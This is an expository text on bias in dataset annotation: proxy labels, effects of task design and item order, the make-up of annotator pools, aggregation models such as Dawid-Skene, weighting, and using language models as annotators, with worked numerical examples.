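Some projects replace annotation with an existing signal, such as user reports as a sign of abuse or star ratings as a sign of approval. These proxies are cheap and plentiful, but they also depend on things other than the construct they are meant to measure.

The clearest example in Jacobs and Wallach comes from American health care. Hospitals used models to select patients for extra help, and many of the models measured a patient's need by the cost of their care. Black patients had less access to care, so they had lower costs than white patients with the same needs. Obermeyer and co-authors found that only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black.

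User reports can fail in the same way. If readers report only posts that really are abusive:

share of posts reported = share that are abusive × chance that someone reports an abusive post

Suppose 10% of posts are abusive in each of two communities. Readers report 30% of the abusive posts in the first community but only 10% in the second, because moderators there ignored their earlier complaints. The reported rates are 3% and 1%, although the true rates are equal. False reports can also distort the comparison by raising a community's reported rate, for example if its opponents organise to report its harmless posts.

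Star ratings come from the writer, who knows better than any annotator whether they were satisfied. But a customer may give two stars because of a late delivery and write only about how good the product is. Customers may also use the scale differently. If satisfied customers usually give three stars in one country and five in another, a rule that counts only reviews with four or more stars as positive will miss most satisfied customers in the first country.

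If two measures rely on the same proxy, comparing them will not reveal problems with that proxy. Jacobs and Wallach point out that criminal risk models that all use arrests as a proxy for crimes will tend to agree. Two abuse classifiers trained on user reports may agree for the same reason. A better check is to have annotators label a random sample from each group directly and compare their labels with the proxy.

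### Five screens for the same tweets

The layout of the task can change the labels even when the definitions stay the same. In late 2022, Kern and colleagues recruited 917 American annotators through Prolific, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned each to one of five task designs. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, then labelled up to 50 tweets. In each design, three people rated each of the 3,000 tweets, which produced 44,900 usable ratings in total.

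| Design | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

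The rates differ by up to 7.4 percentage points for offensive language and 6.7 for hate speech. Drawing 3,000 tweets at random would give a standard error of about 0.9 points for offensive language. However, the tweets were not a random sample, because Kern and colleagues deliberately included many difficult ones, and the original annotators had disagreed about 64% of them. The designs would probably have mattered less for a random sample, and the rates cannot be used to estimate how common hate speech is on Twitter.

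Kern and colleagues suggest two reasons why the single screen produced the fewest labels. The hate speech option came first, so some annotators may have ticked it and moved on. Seeing both options together may also have made annotators focus on how they differed. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and the researchers regret not testing a version with the options reversed. The instructions may have contributed too. They defined offensive language as falling short of hate speech, but also gave an example of a tweet that was both. Annotators who saw the options side by side may have been more likely to treat them as alternatives.

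In the two designs where annotators went through all their tweets twice, they applied each label less often when it came in the second round than when it came in the first. This fits the researchers' suggestion, which they had not yet tested, that annotators got tired.

Kern and colleagues then used the 2018 model BERT to train classifiers on each design's labels for 2,250 of the tweets, and tested them on the other 750. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on positive labels and its accuracy on negative labels. On test labels pooled from all five designs, balanced accuracy ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The single-screen labels produced the weakest classifier for offensive language.

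Classifiers did no better on test labels collected with the same task design as their training labels than on test labels collected with other designs. But the same classifier's score varied with the design used to collect the test labels, especially for offensive language, so a benchmark score partly reflects the layout of the annotation screen.

The classifiers' predictions for hate speech agreed more closely across designs (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.75 and 0.84) than the annotators' majority labels did (0.48 to 0.60). Part of the disagreement between majority labels comes from having only three annotators per tweet, since two such groups would sometimes disagree even if they used the same screen. Training on thousands of labels averages out much of that noise.

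Reiter, Kern and colleagues reanalysed the same 44,900 ratings in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026). The standard deviation of the rates across the five designs was 3.3 points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech, compared with about 5.6 points across 12 ways of setting up the task for language models. This confirms the size of the effect in the original data but does not independently replicate it with new annotators. The media-bias experiment is independent, but it varied definitions rather than screens.

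### The order of questions and texts

In an earlier experiment that varied the order of the questions, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022, *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*) asked 1,007 annotators to label 20 tweets. Some chose one of three categories on a single screen. Others answered a yes-or-no question and saw a second only if their first answer left the category open.

| Design | Hate speech | Offensive only | Neither or don't know |
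|---|---|---|---|
| One question with three options | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech first; if no, offensive language | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language first; if yes, hate speech | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

In both two-question designs, annotators more often gave the answer that let them skip the second question. When hate speech came first, "yes" ended the task for that tweet, and hate speech labels were more common than in any other design. When offensive language came first, "no" ended it, and more tweets received neither label. Some survey respondents give false answers to avoid follow-up questions, and annotators may do the same. In Beck's (2025) dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality*, annotators were less likely to correct an error in a pre-filled answer if they had to supply the right value. Analysts can remove this incentive by asking every question whatever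 the earlier answers, as Kern and colleagues did in their two-screen designs.

The texts an annotator has just read can affect how they label the next one. In an experiment reported in *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), annotators labelled a set of moderately hateful tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after reading less hateful tweets, but only 33% of the time after more hateful ones. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn studied three datasets in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* and found that an item could push the next rating either towards its own rating or away from it. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row.

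Contrast can create a gap between groups if annotators receive texts in batches. Suppose A's posts come from a mild forum and B's from a hateful one, and annotators finish one forum before starting the other. If 20% of each group's posts are borderline and the 51% and 33% rates apply to them, contrast alone lowers B's measured rate by 3.6 points relative to A's (0.2 × 18). Shuffling the posts together gives both groups' posts the same mix of preceding posts on average, though it does not remove contrast.

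Labels may also drift as annotators work. Beck's dissertation reports that annotators became slightly less likely to label statements hateful or offensive as the task went on. Wessel and colleagues found no such drift, even though average reading time fell from 176 seconds for the first article to 104 for the sixth. However, six articles may be too few for drift to appear.

Showing annotators posts in random order conflicts with active learning. If the model selects the posts most likely to be hateful, annotators will read one hateful post after another and may become less willing to label milder ones as hateful. Mixing some randomly chosen posts into each batch would make the sequence less extreme, but the same number of labels would yield fewer hateful posts.

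### Examples in the instructions

Instructions usually include examples, and annotators may imitate them. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets for testing language models, most of them sets of questions that paid workers had written. On average, 73% of the examples in the instructions shared one word pattern, and 61% of the items that workers wrote followed it. In a dataset about how long events last, every example in the instructions began "How long", as did 88% of the questions in the test set.

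The workers might have written such questions without seeing examples, so Parmar and colleagues ran a small test with ten participants. When the instructions contained examples, 68% of the questions about duration used "how long", compared with 38% without them. Of the questions about people and things mentioned in a passage, 32% used "What is the name" with examples and 8% without. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the differences are large.

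Repetitive questions can hide a model's weaknesses. On a dataset of numerical questions, a model trained only on questions that followed the repeated pattern had an F1 of 75.7 on similar questions and 31.8 on the others. Training on the full dataset closed this gap.

These workers wrote texts, so the direct result was a skewed corpus. Annotators who only choose labels cannot copy wording, but they can still infer a rule from the examples. In the tutorial that Kern and colleagues used, every example of hate speech contained a slur. The tutorial also included a tweet that used a slur to criticise racism and classified it as offensive but not hateful, so annotators could learn that a slur alone does not make a tweet hateful. Some may still have concluded that hate speech requires a slur, and they would then miss hatred expressed in polite language. Neither study tested for this kind of error.

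### When a design effect changes the gap between groups

If a design raises every group's rate by the same number of points, the overall rate is biased but the gap between groups stays the same. Such an even shift is unlikely if the design mainly affects borderline texts. In that case:

shift in a group's rate = share of its texts that are borderline × change in the chance that annotators label a borderline text

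Suppose a new annotation screen raises the chance that a borderline text receives the label by 30 percentage points. If 10% of group A's texts and 30% of group B's are borderline, the share of texts labelled rises by 3 points for A and 9 for B, so the gap between the groups changes by 6 points. B might have more borderline texts because the annotators do not know its slang, in which case annotators who know it might find fewer of B's texts borderline.

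The experiments on screens and question order show only the overall shift. Kern and colleagues reported rates for all 3,000 tweets together and did not compare groups of writers. Wessel and colleagues' finding about borderline articles supports the mechanism, but they did not test whether it affects some writers more than others. Since Kern and colleagues published their labels, other researchers could sort the tweets by dialect and compare the five designs, as long as speakers of the dialect check the sorting.

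Evidence of uneven effects is stronger for proxies, as the health care case shows, but there is also some for instructions. Beck (2025) describes a 2019 experiment on bias against African American English, in which Sap and co-authors found that annotators told to consider the writer's dialect and race labelled fewer statements toxic. That instruction drew attention to the group directly, so the result does not show whether a neutral change, such as splitting one screen into two, would affect groups unequally.

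### A procedure for designing the task

Analysts can start by writing down what they want to measure and the standard for applying it, such as whether "offensive" means offensive to the annotator, to the target or to most readers. They should also specify how to label likely borderline cases, including quoted slurs, sarcasm and friendly insults. Asking a separate yes-or-no question for each category lets annotators assign a text to several categories, and an "unclear" option with a space for the reason helps analysts find where the definition fails.

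The next step is a pilot with texts from every group the study will compare. Beck suggests asking annotators to explain their labels at this stage, since doing so for a whole dataset would be too expensive. Two people may give the same label for different reasons, which a measure of agreement would not reveal. Pilots can also expose difficult wording. Wessel and colleagues tested their definitions on 24 people and simplified the language as a result.

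For the main task, Kern and colleagues recommend using more than one design, because no version in their experiment was clearly best. The analyst should assign annotators to designs at random and calculate each group's rate in each design. Testing whether the gap between two groups differs between designs takes many labels. With two groups, two designs and rates near 20%, 500 independent labels in each of the four combinations give a margin of error of about 7 points for the change in the gap, and 5,000 give about 2 points. A small pilot can therefore detect only large effects. If a finding holds in every design, the analyst can report the range of estimates. Averaging across designs does not correct an error they all share, such as a poor definition.

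Each annotator should receive the texts in a different random order, with groups and sources mixed. The order of the answer options can vary too. Parmar and colleagues recommend drawing each annotator's examples at random from a large and varied pool, so that one set doesn't influence everyone in the same way. In a labelling task, the pool should cover every category and group, and include clear cases that lack the most obvious cue, such as hate speech without slurs.

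Finally, the analyst should keep a record of the labelling task. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Reporting had improved over time, but papers still often omitted how researchers trained annotators, how they settled disagreements and how closely the annotators agreed. A useful record includes the full instructions and examples, screenshots of every version of the task, and the rules for which questions appear. For each label, it also includes the version the annotator used, the text's position in the sequence and the time taken, so that other researchers can test for order effects and fatigue.

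## Choosing annotators and combining their labels

Two people who read the same instructions on the same screen can still label a post differently. Whether these differences bias a dataset depends on the annotator pool, the people from whom a project draws its annotators. The pool's make-up matters when a trait predicts which labels people choose and is more or less common in the pool than in the relevant population.

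As with an error in a group's share of the corpus, the size of the effect is the error in the group's share of the annotator pool times the difference between the groups' rates. Suppose young adults make up 60% of the pool but 30% of the population. If they call 20% of posts offensive and older people call 30% offensive, the pool's rate is 3 percentage points too low (0.3 × 10).

The analyst has to decide which population the annotators should represent, such as the general public, a platform's users or the people the posts insult. A pool of annotators that matches one of these populations may not match the others.

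### What majority voting does to a minority view

Many projects have three people label each post and keep the majority label. Suppose 20% of the pool belong to a group whose members would each call a certain post offensive with probability 0.9, while everyone else would do so with probability 0.3. A randomly chosen annotator calls it offensive with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. If annotators decide independently, the chance that at least two out of three do so is:

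3 × 0.42² × 0.58 + 0.42³ = 0.38

A random panel therefore labels the post offensive about 38% of the time, compared with 97% for a panel drawn only from the group and 22% for a panel with no group members. About half of random panels (0.8³, or 51%) include nobody from the group.

Larger panels make the minority view less likely to prevail. The chance of an "offensive" label falls to 35% with five annotators and to about 5% with 101, although 42% of annotators would call the post offensive. This is the right outcome if the label should record what most of the pool thinks, but not if it should record whether the post offends the people it is about, who make up 20% of the pool.

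Analysts can replace the majority label with the share of annotators who chose each label. But a share of 42% could come from a post that different groups of annotators label differently or from one that everybody finds borderline. To tell these cases apart, the analyst needs each annotator's label and group.

### Telling annotators about a writer's dialect

Much of the concern about annotators and African American English (AAE) goes back to *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, by Sap, Card and colleagues (2019). They used the 2016 dialect classifier to estimate the probability that each tweet was in AAE, for the 25,000 tweets that Davidson and co-authors published in 2017 and about 100,000 that Founta and co-authors published in 2018. This probability correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson data and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta data. Its correlations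 with the hate speech labels were much weaker, at −0.06 and 0.14.

The correlations alone do not establish label bias. Davidson and co-authors had searched for tweets using a list of hate speech terms, so their AAE tweets may contain more slurs than AAE tweets in general. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. A control group of annotators saw only the tweet. A second group also saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the writer's race. A third group was encouraged to consider the writer's likely race. Five people in each group labelled each tweet.

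| What annotators saw | AAE tweets called offensive to the annotator | AAE tweets called offensive to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Tweet and likely race of the writer | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Annotators could also answer "maybe", which the researchers counted as half a "yes" when they compared the groups. Both kinds of information significantly reduced ratings of offensiveness to anyone, but only information about race significantly reduced ratings of offensiveness to the annotators themselves.

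The experiment shows that the labels depended on what annotators knew about the writer. It had no reference labels, so it can't show how many of the control group's labels were wrong. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some annotators may have answered "no" to avoid seeming prejudiced. About 75% of the annotators identified as white, so the results may differ in another pool.

Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* that information about the writer can help annotators recognise harmless uses of seemingly offensive words, but can also trigger prejudice and lead them to label harmless posts as hateful. Researchers who want to provide this information can first show it to a random half of the annotators in a pilot, then have speakers of the writer's dialect review the posts that the two halves labelled differently.

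### Annotators' beliefs

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 posts to find out which annotators rate which posts as offensive. Five posts expressed anti-Black views, five were in AAE and five contained swearing, with no overlap. Participants rated how offensive and how racist each post was from 1 to 5, then answered questions about their beliefs, including a set that measured resentment of racial minorities and denial of racial inequality.

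Beliefs mattered most for the anti-Black posts. Participants who scored higher on racist beliefs tended to rate these posts as less racist. The correlation between belief scores and average ratings was −0.57, so beliefs accounted for about a third of the variation between participants. For the AAE posts, the correlation was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1%. No belief or demographic trait was significantly related to how offensive participants found the AAE posts.

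The average offensiveness rating of the anti-Black posts was 3.85 among Black participants and 3.59 among white participants. The researchers had expected white participants to rate the AAE posts as more offensive than Black participants did, but found no significant difference. Replacing white annotators with Black ones may therefore do little to change the labels on AAE posts. The test was narrow, though, because it used only five AAE posts, none of which contained swearing.

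A follow-up study used 571 posts and 173 annotators. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. Conservatives rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberals did. But these posts could contain swearing or reclaimed slurs, and conservatives in the 15-post study had found swearing more offensive, so dialect may explain only part of the difference.

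Both studies asked annotators for their personal opinions. Sap and colleagues note that detailed definitions might reduce variation between annotators, although older datasets with such definitions still show signs of bias against AAE.

### How much demographic traits explain

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduces POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people sampled to match the US population by sex, age and race. In one of its four tasks, 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Black annotators rated the same comments about 0.29 points higher than white annotators did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them about 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults did. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

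The statistical model accounted for differences in how offensive the comments were, but not in how strict the annotators were. Each person rated 50 comments, and 50 ratings from one strict person are much weaker evidence about a group than single ratings from 50 people. When Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026, *Who and What?*) refitted the model with a separate baseline for each annotator, none of the demographic differences remained statistically significant.

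The estimates barely changed. The difference between Black and Asian annotators went from 0.18 to 0.19 points, but its standard error rose from 0.04 to 0.16. The 95% confidence interval now runs from about −0.13 to 0.50, so the data are consistent with no difference and with a difference of half a point. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many annotators, and having the same people rate more comments would hardly narrow it.

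Pei and Jurgens also compared annotators' average ratings with the comments' original scores. The correlation was 0.66 for white annotators and about 0.4 for Black and Asian ones. They infer that the original annotators were probably mostly white. However, each comment had only about nine ratings, and in a representative American sample about one of these would come from a Black annotator. An average of so few ratings is noisy, which lowers its correlation with any other score, so the comparison is only weak evidence about who the original annotators were.

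Another of the tasks, answering questions about short passages, had correct answers. Among the 459 people who did it, those with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher on F1 than those with only a high school education. This analysis also lacked a separate baseline for each annotator, so it may overstate the certainty of the difference.

Two other studies found that demographic traits explained little of the variation in labels. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variance in labels for sexism to differences between tweets. Gender and age had no significant effect, but ethnicity did, and annotators from Africa were much less likely to label a tweet sexist. A large difference between groups can still account for little of the total variance if one group has few annotators.

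Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographic traits help predict how an individual will label a comment. They trained models on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans, with a separate component for each annotator, then added components for groups defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. The group components did not significantly improve the predictions, and randomly assigned groups performed just as well as the demographic ones.

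The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. But groups can differ even when membership predicts individual labels poorly. Suppose 45% of group A and 55% of group B would call a post offensive. Guessing an annotator's label from their group would be right only 55% of the time. Yet a pool drawn only from A would underestimate the rate in an evenly divided population by 5 percentage points, and the majority label from a very large panel of A would almost always differ from that of an equally large panel of B. The models also had about 22 labels from each annotator, which may already have provided most of the information that group membership could add.

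Maurer and colleagues looked for differences that apply only to certain texts or combinations of traits. They analysed four datasets of harmful language, including POPQUORN, using up to 19 annotator traits and more than 300 features of the texts. Their method shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it may miss real ones.

In POPQUORN and a hate speech dataset, no annotator trait had a clear effect on its own, but some combinations did. Annotators found POPQUORN comments more offensive when they contained more hateful words, and this effect was stronger among older people. In the hate speech data, older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives but higher ratings among liberals. An average across all conservatives and liberals could hide both patterns.

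In one of the other datasets, the clearest predictors of an annotator's toxicity rating were whether they thought the comment should be removed and whether they were happy to see it. These answers nearly restate the rating, so they do little to explain it. For a dataset with annotators from several countries, the researchers split the annotators into two random halves with similar demographic profiles. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. Two pools of annotators can therefore match a population on every recorded trait and still produce somewhat different labels.

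### One true label or several

Researchers disagree about how to treat differences between annotators. Some assume that every text has one true label and that anyone who chooses another has made an error. Others argue that some texts have several valid labels because people interpret or experience them differently.

Many questions have a right answer, even if the reference labels get it wrong. Pei and Jurgens checked 50 answers that differed from the reference answers in their reading task and found eight where the annotators were right and the reference was wrong. People also misread texts and click the wrong button, and preserving those mistakes as perspectives would only add noise. A platform also has to either remove a post or leave it up, even when people disagree about it.

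Those who accept that a text can have several valid labels object to using agreement as the main measure of quality. Pei and Jurgens point out that this treats disagreement as error even when a task is subjective. A project can raise agreement by training annotators to think alike or by dropping those who often disagree with the majority. In the voting example, dropping these annotators could remove most of the 20% who find the post offensive.

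Even when several labels can be valid, the choice of annotators and the way to combine their labels depend on what the label should record. For example, participants with high scores for racist beliefs may have sincerely seen little racism in the anti-Black posts. Their ratings belong in an estimate of public opinion, but they are poor evidence of whether a post breaks a rule against racism.

| What the label should record | Suitable annotators | Suitable summary |
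|---|---|---|
| Whether a post breaks a written rule | People who know the rule and understand the writer's dialect | Majority label, or an estimate that allows for annotators' error rates |
| How many members of the public find it offensive | A sample of the public | Share of annotators, weighted if the sample is skewed |
| How many of the people it targets find it offensive | Members of the targeted group | Share within that group |

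### Dawid and Skene's model

If there is one true label, analysts can often improve on majority voting by giving more weight to accurate annotators. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for this in 1979. It estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together, without reference labels:

1. Start with a guess at each text's true label, such as the majority label.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these guesses to estimate their error rates. For a yes-or-no label, these are given by the annotator's recall and false positive rate.
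3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible true label for every text.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the model estimates that 30% of posts are abusive. Annotator 1 has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%, while annotators 2 and 3 each have a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 20%. Annotator 1 labels a post abusive and the other two label it harmless, so the majority label is "harmless". The model compares how likely this pattern is under each possible truth:

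- If the post is abusive: 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0456
- If it is harmless: 0.7 × 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0090

The probability that the post is abusive is 0.0456 / (0.0456 + 0.0090), or 84%, so the model overrules the majority.

This calculation assumes that, given the true label, annotators make errors independently. The model can fail badly if they share a misunderstanding. Suppose four annotators mistake harmless AAE slang for abuse and a fifth, who speaks AAE, does not. The model is likely to treat the four matching labels as true, estimate that the fifth annotator misses abuse, and so give less weight to the only annotator who was right.

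The basic model also assigns each annotator one set of error rates for all texts, so it cannot represent someone who is accurate on standard English but not on AAE. Analysts can estimate separate error rates for each dialect, but this does not correct an error that most annotators share. Analysts can check for such errors by having AAE speakers label a sample of texts independently. A later model by Whitehill and co-authors (2009) accounts for some texts being harder to label than others, but it still estimates a single true label for each text.

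### Testing which view fits a task

The framework of Chew and colleagues, which separates the difficulty of a text from annotators' habits and passing noise, includes a test of whether annotators seem to share one standard. Besides labelling texts, annotators judge whether one another's labels are acceptable. The model then divides the variation in these judgements among four sources:

log-odds that a judge accepts a label = baseline + labeller effect + judge effect + text effect + effect of the labeller–judge pair

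Chew and colleagues applied it to 500 sentence pairs from the VariErr dataset. Four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. Two months later, they judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without being told who had written them.

| Source of variation | Estimated variance | What a large value would mean |
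|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.94 | Labels for some texts are harder to accept, whoever judges them |
| Judge | 1.16 | Some annotators are stricter judges than others |
| Labeller | 0.02 | Some annotators' labels are less acceptable to everyone |
| Labeller–judge pair | 0.23 | Some pairs of annotators interpret texts in similar ways |

If annotators share one standard, differences between texts should account for far more variation than the other sources. If they have individual standards, differences between annotators and between pairs should far exceed differences between texts. The results match neither pattern. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual standards describe the task better, mainly because of the large differences between annotators and the consistent differences between pairs. But differences between texts had about four times the variance of differences between pairs, and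 some annotators may apply a shared standard more strictly than others. With only four annotators, the estimates of how much people differ are also very uncertain.

A second analysis gives their conclusion more support. When the consensus label was treated as correct, the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous texts as on others. But annotators were less likely to reject their own earlier labels on ambiguous texts, so they tended to stand by readings that other people did not share. The evidence is partly circular, because the researchers used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous texts. They also accept that two people may interpret texts alike because they use the same misleading shortcut, not because they share a valid perspective.

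Most projects lack the resources for a second round in which annotators judge one another, but any project in which several people label the same texts can estimate how much labels vary between texts and between annotators. If some texts confuse everyone, the remedy is to clarify the definition or provide more context. If annotators differ consistently, the analyst should find out why before combining their labels.

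### Recruiting for knowledge and experience

Random recruitment works poorly when a task requires knowledge that few people have. If 10% of a pool understands a dialect, 73% of three-person panels will include nobody who does. For AAE, Sap and colleagues suggest recruiting speakers or people who understand that features of the dialect are not inherently toxic. They also found that Black and white annotators rated AAE posts similarly, which is a reason to test this knowledge directly instead of relying on race. Researchers could use a short screening test with questions such as what "he be running" means.

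Annotators' experience of being targeted may also affect their labels. Maurer and colleagues found signs in one dataset that women gave higher toxicity ratings to comments containing slurs related to prostitution. They suggest having many women from different backgrounds label slurs aimed at women, and using fewer annotators for texts whose labels hardly anyone disputes. This costs less than recruiting a large and varied panel for every text.

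Sending different texts to different panels of annotators can create a false gap between groups of writers. If speakers of African American English (AAE) label the AAE posts and a general panel labels the rest, a difference in the measured rate of abuse may come from the panels rather than the posts. Researchers can check this by having both panels label the same random sample of posts from each group.

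Chance differences in who sees which texts can also mislead researchers. Maurer and colleagues found that, by chance, more Hindu annotators in the hate speech dataset had been assigned to texts with many non-standard words, which made Hindu annotators appear to rate such texts as less hateful. Randomly assigning texts within each panel makes large imbalances unlikely, and researchers can find any that remain by tabulating annotator groups against types of text.

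Analysts can carry out these checks only if they keep the individual labels, not just the majority labels. If the dataset has one row per label, with codes for the text and the annotator, they can later recalculate the majority label, the share in each group or Dawid and Skene's estimates. Annotators' traits and beliefs can be sensitive, so a public version may need to use broader categories, such as age bands, or leave some traits out.

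### Weighting the annotators

If the pool has too few people from one group, analysts can give their labels more weight, as pollsters do with survey answers. An annotator's weight is:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the pool

Suppose the group in the voting example makes up half of the relevant population but only 20% of the pool. Each of its members gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and everyone else gets 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Weighting raises the share who call the post offensive from 42% to 60%.

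Weighting makes the estimate less precise because the estimate then depends heavily on a few annotators. With these weights, 100 annotators provide about as much precision as 64 from a representative pool. Weighting also cannot represent a group with no annotators, so it cannot correct the label of a post whose three annotators all come from the majority. It can still correct the overall rate across many posts if they are assigned to annotators at random.

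Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested this approach on training data for classifiers. They started with 12 labels for each of the 3,000 tweets that Kern and colleagues had used to compare annotation screens. They then simulated a population in which half the people were less likely than the original annotators to call a tweet offensive and half were more likely, by 5 to 30 percentage points.

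In one simulated pool, two-thirds of the labels came from the less sensitive half. If the two halves differ from the original annotators by 30 points in each direction, this imbalance lowers the offensive rate by up to 10 points. The researchers gave the less sensitive annotators a weight of 0.75 and the more sensitive ones a weight of 1.5. Because the second weight is twice the first, they included each label from the more sensitive annotators twice.

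They trained classifiers on the balanced, unbalanced and weighted labels, then compared each predicted probability with the share of the original annotators who had called the tweet offensive. Predictions from the unbalanced labels were further from these shares, and the gap grew as the two halves of the population became more different. Weighting removed nearly all the extra error. But F1 was similar for all the classifiers, so an analyst who checked only that score would have missed the problem.

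The results for hate speech were less clear. Weighting did not reliably improve predictions across all tweets, possibly because few of the original labels were positive, but it appeared to help for tweets that closely divided the original annotators. Eckman and colleagues simulated only one set of labels for each combination of settings, so some of the irregular results may be due to chance.

The simulation also made weighting easier than it would be in practice, because the trait used for weighting fully explained the difference between the two halves. Weighting by age and gender does little if labels depend mainly on beliefs that are only loosely related to either. National statistics report age and gender but seldom beliefs, so analysts may need a high-quality survey that asked the public the same questions the annotators answered. Some annotators give false information about themselves,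 which puts them in the wrong group and can leave the weighted estimate biased.

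## Using language models as annotators

When a language model labels a corpus, every text in effect has the same single annotator. If the model tends to read sarcasm literally, no other annotators offset this. But a model can label far more text than a team of people at far lower cost, and researchers have adopted the method quickly. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on the method from 2022 to 2025. Of these, 85 recommended labelling with models, at least under some conditions, and 48 of those 85 did not address how to validate the labels.

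### From a prompt to a label

The analyst chooses a model and writes a prompt containing the category definitions, the text and the permitted answers. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The temperature setting controls how often it picks less probable tokens. At zero it always picks the most probable one, so the same prompt normally produces the same answer, including any mistakes. A script then matches the answer to a category.

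Each of these choices can push labels in one direction, and the choice of model alone can double an estimated effect. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reanalysed an experiment on argumentative writing about science, using eight models to score the texts at temperature zero. The estimated effect of the intervention was 0.11 with scores from Llama 3.1 8B and 0.22 with scores from Gemma 3 27B.

The order of the answers in the prompt may also affect the labels. Eckman and colleagues note that models, like survey respondents, tend to choose the first option and to agree with statements. A prompt that lists "abusive" before "harmless" could therefore raise the measured rate of abuse.

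The number of texts per prompt can also change a model's labels. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, gave models 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, and asked whether a person or an AI had written each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews "AI" in the eight set-ups that showed one at a time, but 11–13% of them in the three set-ups that showed ten at a time. One reason may be contrast between neighbouring texts, which also affects human annotators.

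Finally, the script has to handle answers that fit no category, such as refusals. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts are hateful, and the model refuses to label 50 of the hateful ones but labels the rest correctly. If the script drops those 50 posts, the measured rate of hateful posts is 150 out of 950, or about 16%, instead of 20%. If it counts them as harmless, the rate is 15%.

### A correlation absent from the hand labels

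*Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling, 2025) used four models (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B), each with five prompts, to relabel 2,459 YouTube replies that human coders had labelled. One prompt was the human coders' codebook, three were versions of it with different wording or punctuation, and the fifth came from another team's instructions. Most of the 20 model-prompt pairs matched the human labels on 84–85% of replies, but Llama 3.1 8B matched only 45% with two of the prompts.

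The original study tested, among other things, whether people reply more rationally to satire than to other news videos. The hand labels showed no significant link, but the labels from each of the 20 pairs showed a positive one, and for most pairs it differed significantly from the hand-coded result. A researcher with only the model labels could have concluded that satire encourages rational discussion.

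The share of replies classed as rational also differed between the pairs. With the original codebook and its variants, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 classed fewer replies as rational than the human coders did. More replies were classed as rational with the other team's instructions.

Researchers often choose among models by F1, which for one category is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Stolwijk and colleagues used macro F1, the average of the F1 for "rational" and the F1 for "not rational". This is a stricter test than accuracy when one category is rare. If 15% of replies are rational, a model that labels every reply "not rational" is 85% accurate, but its F1 for "rational" is zero.

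F1 depends on the number of errors of each kind, however, and not on whose texts they affect. Suppose there are 1,000 replies to satire and 1,000 to other news, and 200 in each group are rational. Two models each miss 80 rational replies and wrongly label 80 others as rational:

| | Errors spread evenly | Errors split by genre |
|---|---|---|
| Satire: rational replies missed | 40 | 0 |
| Satire: other replies labelled rational | 40 | 80 |
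| Other news: rational replies missed | 40 | 80 |
| Other news: other replies labelled rational | 40 | 0 |
| F1 for "rational" | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Replies to satire labelled rational | 20% | 28% |
| Replies to other news labelled rational | 20% | 12% |

Both models are also 92% accurate, but the second creates a gap of 16 percentage points between groups that do not differ.

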